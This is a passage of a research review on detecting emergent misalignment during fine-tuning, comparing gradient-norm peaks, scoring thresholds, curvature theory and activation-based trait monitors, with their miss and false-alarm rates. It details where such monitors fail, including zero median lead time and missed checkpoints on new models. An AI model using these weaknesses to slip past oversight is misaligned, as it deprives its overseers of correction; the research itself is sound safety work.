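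The gradient norm at a given point is a property of the loss surface, but when it peaks depends on the path the network takes. Changing the training data also changes the surface. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, showed this by fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The gradient norm spiked at both changes of data. An alarm triggered by any spike would therefore have gone off at the change to safe advice, just as the model began to improve.

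Rao and colleagues found no clear gradient peak within the phases, except one near step 200 that they consider spurious. The adapter's direction also turned sharply near step 200 in the first phase, but they saw no matching change in misalignment. In later phases the direction kept oscillating, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This counts against the peak as a general signal, but it is not a close replication. The gradient norms come from a larger adapter, of rank 32, applied throughout the model. Rao and colleagues also compare the rotation of the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from the rank-32 one, so the two curves come from different training runs.

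None of these studies gives a false-alarm rate for the gradient peak. Turner and colleagues built their models to become misaligned and identified the peak in completed runs. A proper test would apply a preset rule for detecting peaks to matched runs on good and bad advice, as Howe did with negative runs for induction heads.

Any such rule would also have to work despite large differences between models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two random seeds each, and compared them with models trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more with one. The table gives the last checkpoint before misalignment became statistically significant and the share of the coding task learned by then.

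| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8 (93%) | Step 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24 (97%) | Step 12 (75%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant effect | Step 28 (87%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant effect | Step 36 (98.5%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant effect | Step 32 (100%) |

On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the task before misalignment appeared. Stopping early can therefore prevent much of the harm, but task progress is an unreliable warning sign. In two of the seven runs, a warning set at 90 per cent would have come no earlier than the misalignment. The measured onset also depends on the number of test answers, because a small change goes undetected when there are too few.

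### How a threshold makes steady change look sudden

Most studies ask a language model to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and call a coherent answer misaligned if it scores below 30. This threshold can make a steady decline look like a jump. Suppose the average score falls by 10 points at every checkpoint, and individual scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10.

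| Average score | Answers below 30 | Answers below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Almost none | 0.1% |
| 70 | Almost none | 2% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% |
| 40 | 16% | 84% |
| 30 | 50% | 98% |
| 20 | 84% | 99.9% |

With the usual threshold, the model seems almost unchanged while its average score falls from 80 to 50, and then it appears to collapse. Raising the threshold to 50 makes the transition appear two checkpoints earlier. A signal that tracks the average would therefore seem to give warning of a jump in the thresholded rate, although both reflect the same steady decline.

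Real scores need not follow a bell curve. If nearly every answer scores close to 0 or 100, moving the threshold makes little difference to the rate, and a sudden rise in the rate reflects a real change in how often the model gives harmful answers. But in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), further training reduced misalignment by 1.6 percentage points with a threshold of 20 and by 6.7 points with a threshold of 40, using the same scores. Researchers should therefore publish the distribution of scores along with the rate.

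Differences between data sets can also produce a jump. In Rao and colleagues' first experiments, 40 safe examples seemed to correct a misaligned model, which then resisted further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a mostly gradual relation between misalignment and training loss. As the loss fell, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the loss, with some fluctuations. They also tried several learning-rate schedules to look for a different minimum with an equally low training loss but less misalignment, and found none. There is therefore no sign yet of the two competing minima that a first-order transition would require, although the search covered only one model and one data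 set and could have missed different minima that were equally misaligned.

### Curvature and the loss of safety training

A related theory does connect behaviour to the loss surface. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, can weaken a model's safety training. They assume that safe behaviour depends on a few directions in parameter space, and that small movements along them damage it badly. Fine-tuning at first moves the model almost at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends its path towards them.

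The distance moved in the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴. If damage grows exactly as t⁴ and reaches 1 at step 100, it is only 0.06 at step 50 and 0.41 at step 80. The change would look sudden on a graph even though no curvature vanishes and no minimum disappears.

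In principle, one could forecast the damage by measuring the sensitivity and the bending at the start of fine-tuning. But the law gives only a lower limit, applies early in training, and assumes that the original model behaves ideally. It also concerns safety loss from harmless data, not emergent misalignment. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data concentrates curvature in a model's late layers. A curvature alarm could therefore go off during such fine-tuning too, and would not distinguish safety loss from emergent misalignment.

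### Monitors scored against behaviour

The most thorough test of a monitor uses internal activations instead of the loss surface. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) defined seven directions in a model's activations for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 steps, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the model along each direction. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs converted the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm when this prediction exceeded 6 per cent.

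In a test on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs with new data sets, the monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. A monitor based on the training loss missed 47 per cent and flagged 16 per cent.

These are good results for detection, but the monitor gave almost no advance warning. Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6 per cent in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four, so the median lead was zero. All five false alarms at single checkpoints came in runs that later became dangerous, so they could equally count as early warnings.

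The alarm did not go off in any of the 12 runs that stayed below 6 per cent, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22 per cent. Nghiem and colleagues also ran a harder test with good and bad answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the four models, good answers moved the activations about two thirds as far as bad ones or slightly more. The monitor still flagged only 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous ones.

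Some non-malicious data can produce misalignment rates close to the 6 per cent limit, so a slightly different limit would classify such runs differently. In *Position* (2026), the rate was 5.9 per cent for models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent for those fine-tuned on scatological answers. The monitor also needs recalibration for new settings. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers refitted it to that model, and it still missed 16 per cent of them afterwards.

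Other internal signals may appear earlier. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o's activations that corresponds to a toxic persona. This feature sometimes indicated that a training procedure would cause misalignment before sampled answers did. They propose using such features for early warning but do not report how many training steps of warning they provide.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted before fine-tuning began which test questions would receive harmful answers. They measured how close each test question was to the average fine-tuning question in the original model's activations. The closer it was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. They grouped up to 20 questions at a time and reported the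 layer that worked best, so predictions for single questions would probably be less accurate. The method does not predict at which step of fine-tuning the change will come.
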